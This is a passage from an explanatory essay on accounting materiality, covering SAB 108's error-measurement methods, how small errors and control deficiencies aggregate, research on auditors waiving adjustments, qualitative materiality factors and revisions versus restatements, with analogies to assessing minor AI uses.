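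A company that relied on the rollover method could also find it hard to correct the error. To remove the false liability in the fifth year, it would reduce that year's expenses by $100. Only $20 of that reduction belongs to the fifth year, so the other $80 would overstate that year's profit. The correction could itself be a material error. The SEC's staff knew of companies in this position that had concluded the false item should stay on the balance sheet forever.

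The iron curtain method fails in the opposite case. If the company removes the whole liability in the fifth year, no error remains in the balance sheet, so the method counts zero even though profit for that year is wrong by $80.

Both methods can be written in terms of the error standing in the balance sheet. If that error is *B₀* at the start of the year and *B₁* at the end, then, ignoring signs,

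rollover = B₁ − B₀

iron curtain = B₁

SAB 108 has another example, in which a company books some sales in the wrong year. At the end of last year it had recorded $110 of revenue too early, and at the end of this year $50. This year's revenue is therefore missing the $110 and includes $50 that belongs to next year, so it is $60 too low. Here the rollover method gives the larger figure:

| Case from SAB 108 | Error at start of year | Error at end of year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
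|---|---|---|---|---|
| False liability left in place | $80 | $100 | $20 | $100 |
| False liability removed | $80 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Sales booked in the wrong year | $110 | $50 | $60 | $50 |

The SEC staff concluded that a company must measure each error both ways and adjust its accounts if either result is material. If correcting everything at once would distort the current year, the company should correct the earlier years' figures, even though the errors were immaterial to those years. It can do this the next time it files those years' accounts, without amending its old reports.

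In Deloitte's case, the choice of method changes how close Sven's Security comes to its $800,000 limit. If the $275,000 of false payables is still there at the end of the second year, the iron curtain total is $675,000, which is $125,000 below the limit. The two errors add together because both understate profit. The rollover total is $400,000, because it leaves out the payables error, which arose a year earlier.

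Many companies presumably had old errors on their balance sheets when SAB 108 came out. The SEC's staff allowed a company that had properly applied a single method to correct the accumulated error once, through its opening balances, without restating earlier years. The company had to disclose the nature and amount of each error, when and how it arose, and that the company had previously considered it immaterial. An organisation that totals its minor AI uses for the first time may find a similar backlog. A one-time disclosure would let it admit the problem without reopening every past classification.

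The requirement to use both methods had critics. In 2008, some American securities lawyers thought that companies were restating their accounts too often, and that errors that became material only when added up over several years should not require a restatement. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, reports that restatements fell by almost a fifth in 2025, continuing a long decline. This makes it hard to argue that SAB 108 led to ever more restatements, although the decline could reflect better accounts or more lenient judgments.

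An AI use needs both measures if its errors last. An email sent to the wrong department wastes somebody's time once, so a yearly count is enough. A wrong diagnosis stays in a patient's record until someone removes it. If an AI scribe adds 1,000 of these a year and none are removed, an annual review that counts only new errors will report 1,000 every time. After five years there will be 5,000 wrong records, and any of them could mislead a doctor, however old the mistake is.

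### When a small practice grows

An accounting method can become a problem without anybody making a new mistake. Some companies had argued to the SEC staff that they should be able to follow industry custom even where it conflicted with the accounting rules. The staff rejected the argument because authoritative accounting rules take precedence over industry practice. It explained that such a custom might develop when there are few transactions and the results are clearly inconsequential, and then never change as the transactions grow in number or importance.

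A software company might include a few free training sessions with its products and record the whole price as software revenue, although the rules require it to record part of the price when it provides the training. With ten sessions a year, the error would be immaterial. If the sessions grow to a fifth of what customers pay for, the company can't defend its method by saying the error was immaterial at first.

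Accounting has an advantage here over the EU's AI Act. The training sessions lose their exemption from the accounting standard when they become material, but an AI use does not come under the Act's high-risk duties just because it grows.

### Combining weaknesses

Most low-tier AI uses have no known errors to list, so a risk team is usually judging what a tool could do wrong. Auditors make the same kind of judgment about control deficiencies, using a separate procedure from the one for errors. A control deficiency is a weakness in an organisation's checks, such as a supervisor approving invoices without reading them. It can exist for years before an error gets through.

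Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor judges how severe a deficiency is by how large an error could get past the company's controls, and by whether there is a reasonable possibility of that happening. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage or a range. Severity does not depend on whether an error has actually occurred, and PLI, an organisation that trains lawyers, notes that practitioners call this part of the analysis the "could factor".

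The most serious finding is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will neither prevent a material error nor catch it in time. Several deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness even if each is less severe alone. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to group deficiencies that affect the same account or disclosure, the same claim about an account (for example, that the customers listed as owing money exist), or the same part of the control system.

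Weaknesses in successive checks can combine much faster than errors do. Suppose $4 million of billing errors enter a company's system each year, and three checks each catch 80% of the errors that reach them. The results below assume that the checks work independently:

| Checks that have failed | Share of errors that get through | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | $32,000 |
| One | 4% | $160,000 |
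| Two | 20% | $800,000 |
| All three | 100% | $4 million |

If an auditor assesses the three failures separately, each appears to add $128,000 to the errors that get through. The total is $384,000, well below a limit of $2.5 million. When all three checks fail together, the increase is nearly $4 million. Each separate assessment is correct, but it assumes that the other two checks still work.

The same assumption can lie behind low ratings for AI uses. A drafting tool may be rated low-tier because an employee reviews the drafts, and a tool that summarizes the source documents may be rated low-tier because the employee is expected to read the originals too. If the employee reviews the drafts using only the summaries, both ratings depend on a check against the originals that nobody is doing.

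Grouping by account also reduces the work. If a team sorts 40 uses into eight groups of five, according to the decision or record they affect, it has 80 pairs to check instead of 780. The team could still miss a dangerous pair split between two groups, so the choice of groups matters.

The auditor judges how large an error could be from the amounts exposed to the weakness and the current and expected volume of activity. The PCAOB also lets the auditor consider compensating controls, which are other checks that might catch what the weak one misses. These count only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. In the company with a $2.5 million limit, a finance director's review would not qualify if the director investigated only when monthly revenue differed from the forecast by more than $5 million. Many organisations rely on a similarly coarse check for minor AI uses,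 such as waiting for complaints.

Auditors must evaluate every deficiency they notice, but they don't have to plan their work to find deficiencies that would fall short of a material weakness even in combination. This keeps the cost of the audit down, but auditors need some idea at the outset of which small deficiencies could add up to a material weakness.

### The case of Magnum Hunter

In March 2016, the SEC (2016) announced a settlement with Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil company, over how it and its advisers had evaluated a weakness in its controls. The company had grown mainly by buying other businesses. Kess and Cohn, in *SEC Enforcement of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, report that its revenue rose from $6 million in 2009 to $23 million in 2010 and over $100 million in 2011. Its accounting department could not keep up, and from November 2011 the company stopped closing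 its books every month.

In February 2011, the partner in charge of the outside audit told the company's finance chiefs and audit committee that the department had "manpower issues". A year later, a consultant testing the controls wrote that the potential for error in such a compressed work environment "presents substantial risk". The consultant still classified the understaffing as only a significant deficiency, which is a problem that deserves attention but is less severe than a material weakness. The audit partner reached the same conclusion, and the company told investors that its controls were effective.

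The partner reasoned that the audit had found no material errors, that the existing staff were competent though overworked, and that the company had recently hired more. The company's two finance chiefs also relied on the absence of a known material error. According to the SEC, they should instead have asked whether a material error could get through. Planned improvements were irrelevant because the company had to judge its controls as they stood at the end of the year. Kess and Cohn recount that the SEC also found the partner had not adequately considered the amounts and volume of transactions exposed to the understaffing, or its possible future consequences.

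Magnum Hunter agreed to pay $250,000, subject to a bankruptcy court's approval. The chief financial officer agreed to pay $25,000 and the consultant $15,000. The SEC suspended the chief accounting officer and the audit partner from practising before it as accountants, though both could apply for reinstatement after a year. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The case also centred on one broad weakness rather than a collection of small ones. But that weakness affected every account the department handled, much as a fault in a shared AI model would affect every tool built on it.

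Fewer auditors may have to make these judgments. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the SEC has proposed to exempt about 1,700 more companies from having to get an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. The exemption would cover companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion, up from $700 million now, and all new listings for their first five years. Some of the newly listed companies will be growing fast, as Magnum Hunter was. However, an auditor's opinion is no guarantee, since the one Magnum Hunter received repeated management's mistake.

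## How often do auditors let material totals pass, and why?

Audit standards apply the same limit whether a client's accounts contain one large error or many small ones. Researchers have tested whether auditors apply it evenly, some by giving auditors invented cases and others by studying real audit files.

Auditors waive a proposed correction, or adjustment, when they accept management's refusal to record it. Auditing standards allow this for immaterial errors, but they prohibit a clean opinion when the waived errors are material, alone or together.

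### One large error or thirteen small ones

The closest test of how auditors treat totals is an experiment in *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* (Braun, 2001), which gave written cases to 155 audit partners and managers. In some cases a single error was material, and in others each error was immaterial but the total was material. The auditors were more likely to waive correction, in breach of the standards, when the material amount was made up of small errors than when it was a single error.

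Suppose the limit is $2.5 million. One error of $2.6 million and thirteen errors of $200,000 distort profit equally. But management can truthfully call each of the thirteen immaterial, and the auditor can't say which one has to be corrected, because correcting any of them would bring the total down to $2.4 million, below the limit. An AI risk team that found its 240 low-tier uses too harmful in total might have the same argument with the 240 managers responsible for them.

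That explanation is a guess. Braun was testing whether auditors respond to rewards and risks. The size of the client's fees, the measure of reward, made no difference. Three factors tied to lawsuit risk did: the client's financial health, how subjective the error was, and whether the errors together raised or lowered profit. Their effect depended on how the errors were combined.

A written case leaves out much of a real audit, including the colleagues who review the decision. Braun's study also appeared less than two years after SAB 99, so some participants may not have absorbed the SEC staff's warning about totals.

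### What the audit files show

Auditors once commonly waived errors in real audits, even material ones. According to Braun, Wright and Wright (1997) found in *An Examination of Factors Affecting the Decision to Waive Audit Adjustments* that auditors waived about half of the material errors.

Joe, Wright and Wright found much less waiving in a later study, *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment*. They examined the working papers of 163 audits that one of the four largest firms carried out in 2002. The auditors had proposed 458 adjustments, fewer than three per audit, and 24.2% were waived. Enron and other scandals had just put auditors under scrutiny, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year. The researchers describe a "dramatic reduction" from earlier studies and suggest that auditors and clients had become more cautious.

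Wright and Wright's percentage is a share of material errors, while the 24.2% is a share of all proposed adjustments, many of which were probably immaterial. If auditors waive immaterial errors more readily than material ones, they waived less than 24.2% of material errors in 2002, and the improvement was larger than the difference between the two percentages.

Auditors in 2002 were more likely to waive an adjustment if the same one had come up before. This can be reasonable, as with a long-standing disagreement over a small estimate, but a repeated error can also accumulate on a balance sheet for years. Auditors also waived more often for clients with stronger controls, especially large clients, and for clients they had served longer, although Joe and colleagues saw no pattern of favouring the long-standing clients.

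Enron had a backlog of errors that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had waived. According to a 2001 account of the company's restatement, quoted in Brennan and Gray's paper on materiality, about $92 million of the reduction in earnings for 1997 to 2000 came from adjustments and reclassifications that Andersen had recommended but not insisted on. Enron had persuaded the auditors that the amounts were immaterial. The $92 million was already in the auditors' records, though Enron's collapse had much larger causes.

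### Totals that nobody calculates

Auditors can also let a material total pass because they never calculate it. As the invoice example showed, they have to project an error found in a sample onto everything the sample represents. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, studied inventory and receivables errors in the files of real audits by three large firms. The auditors often did not project the errors, and the reason they recorded most often was that the error was immaterial.

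This reasoning is circular, because an auditor can't know whether a sample error is immaterial until projecting it. The errors in the three invoices came to $18,000, less than 1% of the company's $2.5 million limit. Projected onto all the receivables, they came to $720,000, or 29% of the limit. If samples from four accounts each gave the same result, an auditor who didn't project would list $72,000 of errors, but the projected total would be $2.88 million, which is over the limit.

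Most of the errors in Elder and Allen's files were small compared with the auditors' limits, so many of the omissions may have been harmless. But the auditors also did not explicitly consider sampling risk, the chance that a sample contains proportionally fewer errors than the population. Elder and Allen warn that leaving out seemingly immaterial amounts could raise the risk of a wrong opinion to an unacceptable level.

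For larger errors, auditors often argued that the mistake was confined to one part of the population. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo (1986) suspected that the details of an error make it look unique, so auditors wrongly treat it as a one-off. *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency* (Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler, 1994) built on their work.

Suppose an urn holds 10,000 balls, 200 of them red, and each red ball has a unique scratch. Someone draws 150 balls and gets three red ones. Because their scratches are unique, the person sets them aside as special cases and wrongly concludes that the urn has no more red balls, when 197 remain. In an audit, the scratch might be a temporary worker, an unusual contract or a mistyped date.

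Treating an error as isolated can still be right. At Sven's Security, management and the auditors looked for similar errors before concluding there were none. In later work, Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers noted that auditors commonly isolate errors they believe are confined to a well-defined group of items. That is reasonable if someone has checked the rest of the group and the group's boundaries are correct.

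Auditors seem to recognise that some errors are signs of others. In *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003), 78 government auditors each worked through four written cases and tended to project systematic errors, that is, to use them to estimate the error in the whole population. An auditor would probably see a faulty AI tool's failures as systematic if one department reported ten identical ones, but might see them as unrelated if ten departments reported one each.

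### How the list is laid out

The format of the error list can change an auditor's decision even when the list is complete. Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005) ran an experiment with the two summary formats audit firms then used. The rollover method counted only the current year's error, and the iron curtain method counted the whole accumulated error. Each auditor saw only one of the two, in the layout his or her own firm used.

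Auditors were more likely to insist on a correction when they saw the error in whichever format made it look larger. This held across errors of different sizes, degrees of subjectivity and effects on income.

The researchers recommended requiring a correction whenever an error was material under either approach, and the SEC staff adopted that rule the following year in SAB 108. So the experiment is a poor guide to how American auditors treat such errors now. It is still good evidence that the way a form presents an error can change what experienced professionals decide to do about it.

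The level of detail in the accounts also affects how much error auditors tolerate. In *Financial statement disaggregation decisions and auditors' tolerance for misstatement*, experienced auditors required smaller errors to be corrected when the income statement broke its figures into more line items. The effect was much weaker when the detailed figures appeared only in the notes. The auditors also disagreed considerably about whether the detailed figures were a proper benchmark for materiality, and about what existing guidance required.

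### Netting under pressure

Auditors more readily waive errors that offset one another in the client's income. Ruhnke and Schmidt (2019), in *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements*, analysed a large sample of real adjustments from one of Germany's Big Four audit firms, looking at whole audits as well as single errors. They found that offsetting played a key role in decisions to waive. The sample included unlisted companies, and smaller audit firms might behave differently.

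Netting can hide large expenses and errors. At the American company Waste Management, executives used one-time gains to erase about $490 million of current expenses and errors left over from earlier years, according to an SEC account quoted in *Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018). The SEC sanctioned Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor, for allowing it.

Messier and Schmidt tested how auditors handle such errors by giving a written case to 143 German auditors with an average of 14.5 years of experience. The fictional client had operating profit of about €8 million, and overall materiality was €400,000. Performance materiality for single accounts was €200,000. The audit team had found two errors in estimates, one raising income and one lowering it. Each was well over €400,000, but their net effect was below overall materiality.

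The researchers varied whether the errors were in the same account and how much pressure the auditors faced. Some auditors read that the client was of minor importance to them and had no objection to the corrections. Others read that it was one of the firm's largest clients, that its finance chief was pushing back against "minor issues", and that correcting both errors would cost the executives their bonus. For some of those under pressure, the net effect also exceeded the €200,000 working limit.

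| Share of auditors requiring full correction | Errors in the same account | Errors in different accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure, small net effect | 68% | 96% |
| Pressure, small net effect | 68% | 74% |
| Pressure, larger net effect | 70% | 75% |

Most auditors in every group insisted on correcting both errors. When the errors were in the same account, about a third accepted netting with or without pressure, perhaps because the standards say it may be appropriate there. When the errors were in different accounts, where netting is harder to justify, pressure reduced the number who insisted on correcting both from 22 of 23 to 17 of 23. This is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but it is a difference of only five auditors.

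Each additional year of experience raised an auditor's odds of requiring full correction by 18% without pressure and lowered them by 15% with it. If an auditor has a 75% chance of requiring full correction, these estimates imply that one with ten more years of experience would have a chance of about 94% without pressure and 37% with it. More experienced auditors may know the rules better but also be better at finding arguments for a client they want to keep.

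That explanation is tentative, because Messier and Schmidt hadn't predicted the result and a second experiment only partly supports it. They gave 31 more auditors a version that kept the finance chief's pushback but didn't mention the client's importance, and compared them with the original group that had faced no pressure. Experience still had a less favourable effect under pressure than without it, but each extra year lowered the odds by only about 2%. In the example, ten more years would reduce the chance from 75% to 71%. The large effect in the main experiment could therefore have come from the client's importance, or partly from chance.

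Partners, like more experienced auditors, required corrections less often. When the errors were in different accounts and the client was applying pressure, 32 of 34 auditors below partner level required corrections that would cost management its bonus, but only 8 of 13 partners did. Partners have to keep clients, and they make the final decision in a real audit. Thirteen partners is a small sample, though.

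Some of the leniency may come from how auditors and managers bargain. Messier and Schmidt describe a 2010 experiment by Hatfield and colleagues in which a client gave way on a small, clear-cut error before the two sides discussed a large, subjective one. The concession affected how the large error was resolved, and the researchers argued that it made the auditor feel obliged to concede something in return. A client could likewise correct several minor errors to gain goodwill for the one that matters.

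The standards also leave room for argument when the total error in an account exceeds performance materiality but not overall materiality. Some auditors told Messier and Schmidt that the financial statements as a whole are still acceptable in that case, while others said that one materially wrong account makes the whole set materially wrong. In the experiment, most auditors required correction.

### What makes auditors hold firm

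Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied real errors from 2003 to 2006 and found that auditors were less likely to let managers waive material errors as audit fees rose, the opposite of what we would expect if fees bought leniency. Managers are under pressure to report good results when many financial analysts follow their companies, and auditors' concern for their own reputations weakened the effect of that pressure.

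The auditors in Braun's study also ignored the size of the fee, but those in Messier and Schmidt's were more lenient when an important client pushed back. These findings may be compatible. A high fee may pay for more work and come from a prominent company, where a missed error would be embarrassing, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the client is threatening to leave.

Keune and Johnstone also found that companies were less likely to waive material errors when their audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, had more financial expertise. An organisation that totals its minor AI uses could similarly send the total to someone who understands the calculation and doesn't run any of the tools.

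### What happens after the errors are waived

*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2022) uses a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Waived adjustments were associated with more material misstatements and with incentives to meet or beat earnings targets. In the following year, auditors worked more, charged higher fees and proposed more adjustments, which the researchers think was a response to the added risk.

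A company that leaves an error in place to save an afternoon may therefore have more new errors in next year's audit, though waiving may not be the cause. Companies with weak accounting departments would probably waive more errors and also make more new ones. If so, correcting the old errors would not prevent the new ones. In an exploratory analysis that controlled for the amount of proposed adjustments, auditors were also less likely to resign from clients that waived more. Auditors may stay with clients they have accommodated, or they may waive errors mainly for clients they consider safe.

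A company can also correct an immaterial error in accounts it has already published. *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (2021), by the same three researchers, found that these errors tended to precede further errors, both material and immaterial, as well as material weaknesses in controls and SEC letters questioning the accounts. Share prices fell modestly when companies announced the corrections, and fell more when the corrections involved several issues.

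*New Research from the Eller College Shows Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (Eller College of Management, 2021) describes a sample of 3,559 corrections between October 2008 and December 2015. Over that period, the frequency of immaterial corrections rose from 4% to more than 10%, while that of material corrections fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. The researchers consider this consistent with managers catching problems before they became severe. Managers may also have become more willing to call an error immaterial, which lets them avoid a formal restatement.

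Either way, errors were useful as warnings even when they were too small to matter to investors. A log of minor AI faults might serve the same purpose. Ten harmless mistakes in one tool's summaries could show that nobody is reviewing the summaries, which would matter more than the mistakes themselves.

### The case that audits mostly work

Much of this evidence is old. The files that Joe and colleagues read date from 2002, and the errors Keune and Johnstone studied end in 2006, the year of SAB 108. Elder and Allen's study appeared before SAB 99 and the PCAOB existed. Many of the waived errors were probably immaterial, and auditors were entitled to waive those.

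Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue in *The State of Audit Quality* (2025) that audits of listed American companies are now very accurate. They counted serious restatements, in which a company warns investors not to rely on accounts it has already published. About 8.5% of accounts for 2005 later needed one. The rate fell below 5% by 2007 and was around 1% to 2% in the most recent years to 2022. Weighted by company size, it was under 0.5% near the end of that period. Share-price losses around these announcements averaged about 0.025% of the market's value a year, or $250 for every $1 million invested.

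Doxey and colleagues acknowledge that restatements reveal only the errors that are discovered, and they discuss several attempts to estimate the rest. In one survey, no executive directly admitted to financial statement fraud at their company, but indirect questioning implied a rate of 12.4% over five years, with an uncertainty range from 1.2% to 23.6%. Doxey and colleagues respond that such estimates need strong assumptions, and that new auditors, new executives, short sellers and recessions all tend to expose old errors. They say that even if the true rate were double the known rate, it would be below 5% in most years.

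Doxey and colleagues also point out that PCAOB inspectors judged 4,412 audits deficient between August 2004 and July 2021, but that the inspections uncovered only 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits. An audit is deficient when the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, even if the opinion was right. They consider the extreme case of an auditor who does no work and signs off on accounts that happen to be correct. They argue that such an auditor would eventually be wrong, so accuracy over many audits is a fair test.

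Restatements are a weak test for waived totals, though, because the errors are already in the audit file and the people who know about them have agreed that they don't matter. A restatement requires somebody to reopen that judgment and call the errors material. Managers often resist doing so. According to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, a study of companies' letters to the SEC found that the companies frequently called errors immaterial even when the errors exceeded 5% of earnings. The low restatement rate is good evidence that few accounts contain errors large enough to cause a public correction, but weaker evidence of how often auditors accept a total just over the limit.

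### The disputed inspection results of 2026

The latest American inspection results also look good, perhaps implausibly so. In August 2026 the PCAOB published reports on its 2025 inspections of the largest firms' audits. A critic on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, calculated that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined. The rate had been 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

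Chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 20% to 8%. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each of the four firms, and the critic puts the odds of a random fall that large at one in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%. The critic suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient, because the SEC had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required staff reductions. The reports also came out months later than the year before and were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. The critic admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

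There is some evidence for a real improvement. While the 2025 inspections were still under way, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said the board could anticipate "with certainty" that deficiency rates would fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. He said this before the new chair took office in February 2026. But he did not say how far the rates would fall, and his forecast can't show what happened to the draft findings afterwards.

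The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*. BDO's rate had been 60% a year earlier. The remaining gap could reflect better work at the Big Four or gentler treatment of them. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so these percentages don't represent audits in general, as the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB inspection reports* points out on behalf of the profession.

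The PCAOB's new board plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That could catch a fault that affects hundreds of audits. It could also make waived errors harder to study, since Choudhary and colleagues relied on audits that the PCAOB had inspected individually.

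## When is a small error material for reasons other than size?

An auditor who has decided that an error is small still has to ask what effect it has. A qualitative factor is a circumstance other than size that can make a small error material. The SEC's staff listed nine in SAB 99, and the PCAOB lists sixteen in an appendix to AS 2810. Neither list can be applied mechanically. The SEC staff said only that these circumstances "may well" make a small error material, and noted that their list is not exhaustive.

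### The factors

Some of the factors concern thresholds that investors watch. A small error can turn a loss into a profit, or hide a fall in earnings or a failure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. An investor may not care whether a company earned $10 million or $10.1 million, but would probably care whether it made $50,000 or lost $50,000.

A small error can also be material when a contract or regulation sets a threshold. Suppose a bank loan requires the borrower's profit to be at least three times its interest bill of $10 million. If the borrower earns $29.9 million and reports $30.1 million, an error of less than 1% hides a breach that might let the bank demand repayment. An error can also raise profit just enough to trigger managers' bonuses, in which case the people who prepared the accounts may have gained from it.

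An unlawful act can have consequences far larger than the amount recorded. Under the PCAOB's standard, a small illegal payment can be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a $20,000 bribe could be material if there were a reasonable possibility that the company would lose a $60 million contract as a result.

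Where the error falls also matters. The SEC staff give the example of a small segment that management has described as important to future profits. If a retailer with sales of $2 billion tells investors that its future lies in an online service with sales of $10 million, overstating the service's sales by $4 million changes the company's total by 0.2% but the service's by 40%. The PCAOB also separates recurring earnings from one-off gains. A company that records a $1 million gain on a building as ordinary income has the right total profit, but investors may expect another million next year.

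An error of a given size is also more likely to be material when the correct figure can be estimated accurately. The FASB compared unpaid bills, which a company can estimate quite accurately, with possible losses in court, which it can't. A difference that would be material for the bills might be trivial for the lawsuits.

### A material error of 1%

Suppose a company with 10 million shares earned $49.8 million last year and $49.5 million this year. It records $0.5 million of January's profit in December and so reports $50 million. The error is 1% of profit, well under the customary 5% threshold.

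| | Correct accounts | Reported accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $49.5 million | $50 million |
| Change from last year | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| Earnings per share (forecast: $5.00) | $4.95 | $5.00 |
| Executive bonuses (due at $50 million) | Not earned | Earned |

An auditor could hardly call this error immaterial. If the correct profit had been $55 million, the same $0.5 million would have changed none of these results, and the auditor could probably have waived it.

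In symbols, an error *e* carries a correct figure *x* over a line *T* when

x < T ≤ x + e

so its importance depends on the gap between *x* and *T*. A percentage limit takes no account of that gap.

The $0.5 million could also consist of five errors of $100,000. Any one of them alone would leave profit at $49.6 million, below both last year's figure and the forecast, so an auditor who applied the factors to each error separately would pass all five. The PCAOB requires auditors to apply the factors to errors in combination as well, and a reviewer of minor AI uses would need to consider those uses together as well wherever a legal limit applies to their combined effect.

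### Deliberate small errors

An accidental error will not often raise profit enough to meet the forecast. If the correct profit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the $10 million below the forecast, an unrelated overstatement of $0.5 million will make up the shortfall one time in 20. A manager who knows the shortfall can choose an error large enough to cover it.

The SEC staff's main argument is that a manager who misstates profit on purpose to "manage" earnings presumably believes the result would matter to investors. The staff wrote that intent doesn't make an error material by itself, but it can be significant evidence that the error is material.

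They also objected to companies treating a percentage limit as an allowance for errors up to that size. Suppose a company's annual profits over three years are $50 million, $49.5 million and $49 million, but it reports $50 million, $50.5 million and $51 million. The largest error is about 4%, so every year passes a 5% test, but the reported figures show growth of 1% a year when profits actually fell by 1% a year.

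Deliberate errors can be unlawful even when they are immaterial. The law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, in enough detail to satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. This standard is different from materiality. The staff thought a company was unlikely ever to meet it while senior managers recorded errors, or knowingly left them in place, to manage earnings. Insignificant errors from the ordinary running of a system generally don't break the rule. Anyone who knowingly falsifies the books can face criminal liability.

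The staff did not believe the FASB meant its exemption for immaterial items to let companies misapply its standards whenever the amounts are small. But they said that immaterial deliberate errors are unlawful "in certain circumstances", not always. Where reasonable accountants could disagree about the right treatment, leaving an item uncorrected may be acceptable.

Under US securities law, an auditor who discovers an illegal act must inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This duty applies whether or not the amount is material, and even if another error offsets it. If senior managers are involved, the PCAOB requires the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud even when the amount is small, because the error may point to a wider problem with their integrity.

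The effort management put into a small error can also help show whether it is material. A company can normally leave a tiny error uncorrected if fixing it would be expensive. But if management has already built a system to calculate an immaterial amount, the PCAOB treats that as a possible sign of management's motives.

### Excusing large errors

SAB 99 lists factors that can make a small error material. Many companies use the same factors to argue that large errors are immaterial. In *Assessing Materiality* (2022), Paul Munter, the SEC's acting chief accountant, objected that using the factors in reverse might be inappropriate.

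The argument fails because the factors were written for errors already judged small. Suppose a company earns $50 million and reports $65 million. It earned $40 million the year before, analysts had forecast $45 million, its executives earned bonuses if profit reached $48 million, and it has no loans. The error overstates profit by 30%, but the correct figure would also have shown a rise in profit, beaten the forecast and triggered the bonuses.

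Munter wrote that qualitative arguments for treating a large error as immaterial become harder to sustain as the error grows, but he did not rule them out. Such an argument can be reasonable when a company barely breaks even. If it earns $100,000, an error of $30,000 is 30% of earnings, but few investors would care.

Companies had also told Munter's staff that an error was immaterial because other companies had made it too, which they said reflected a widely held view and not an intention to misstate. Munter was not persuaded, because intent can be evidence that an error is material, but a lack of intent is not evidence that it is immaterial.

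Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money on the stock market to buy a private business, were among those making this argument. In April 2021, SEC staff had issued a statement on how SPACs should account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. That statement led to 1,155 restatements by SPACs, according to *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

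The companies' argument has some merit. If every SPAC makes the same error, an investor choosing between two SPACs may not be misled about which is better. But an investor comparing a SPAC with another kind of company could be, and one who owns shares in fifty SPACs has the error fifty times. The total harm is greater when every SPAC makes the same error.

Munter's staff had heard other arguments that would excuse almost any error, such as that investors don't use a particular line of the accounts, or don't use old accounts at all. The statement has no legal force and gives the staff's views, not the Commission's.

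### From restatements to revisions

A material error in published accounts requires a full restatement, in which the company reissues the accounts and warns investors not to rely on the old ones. For errors that were immaterial to the old accounts, SAB 108 allows a less prominent correction, called a revision. Munter noted that revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020.

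The innocent explanation is that companies' controls and audits improved, so fewer serious errors reached the published accounts. The total number of restatements did fall every year from 2013 to 2020. If full restatements in a market fall from 650 to 110 while revisions stay at 350, the share of revisions rises from 35% to 76% without anybody misjudging an error.

Doxey and colleagues found low rates of full restatements, which fit the innocent explanation, and 19 of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed thought audit quality in the market was strong. But the rates also fall when companies wrongly call material errors immaterial.

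The trend has since reversed. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, full restatements fell from 28% of the total in 2013 to 18% seven years into the series, then rose to 38% in 2022. These figures exclude the SPACs' warrant corrections, which would otherwise dominate them. According to Mondaq's *What happened with financial restatements in 2021*, full restatements that year were 62% of the total with SPACs and 24% without them.

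Munter's March 2022 statement may have made companies more cautious, although the share excluding SPACs had already risen by three percentage points in 2021. Full restatements were still common in 2024, when 140 companies other than SPACs reissued accounts in the first ten months, a nine-year high (Zank, 2024). Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* shows that restatements fell from 477 to 391 in 2025, but those totals include both kinds, so they don't show how companies were classifying their errors.

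A better test is to look at the revised errors themselves. Rachel Thompson, an accounting professor at the University of Texas at El Paso, found that 45% of revisions met at least one of the official criteria for materiality or exceeded a customary threshold such as 5% of net income. Her study is described in *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Center for Audit Quality counted 4,441 revisions and 1,352 full restatements between 2013 and 2022. If 45% of those revisions should have been full restatements, the true total would have been about 3,350, or two and a half times the number counted.

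That is probably too high, since meeting one criterion doesn't prove that an error is material. But share prices offer some support for Thompson's suspicion. They fell more in the month of the announcement when a revision met a criterion than when it met none, and about as much as for full restatements that were similar on the same criteria. There was no such difference between revisions in the three days around the announcement, so investors seem to have taken some time to notice.

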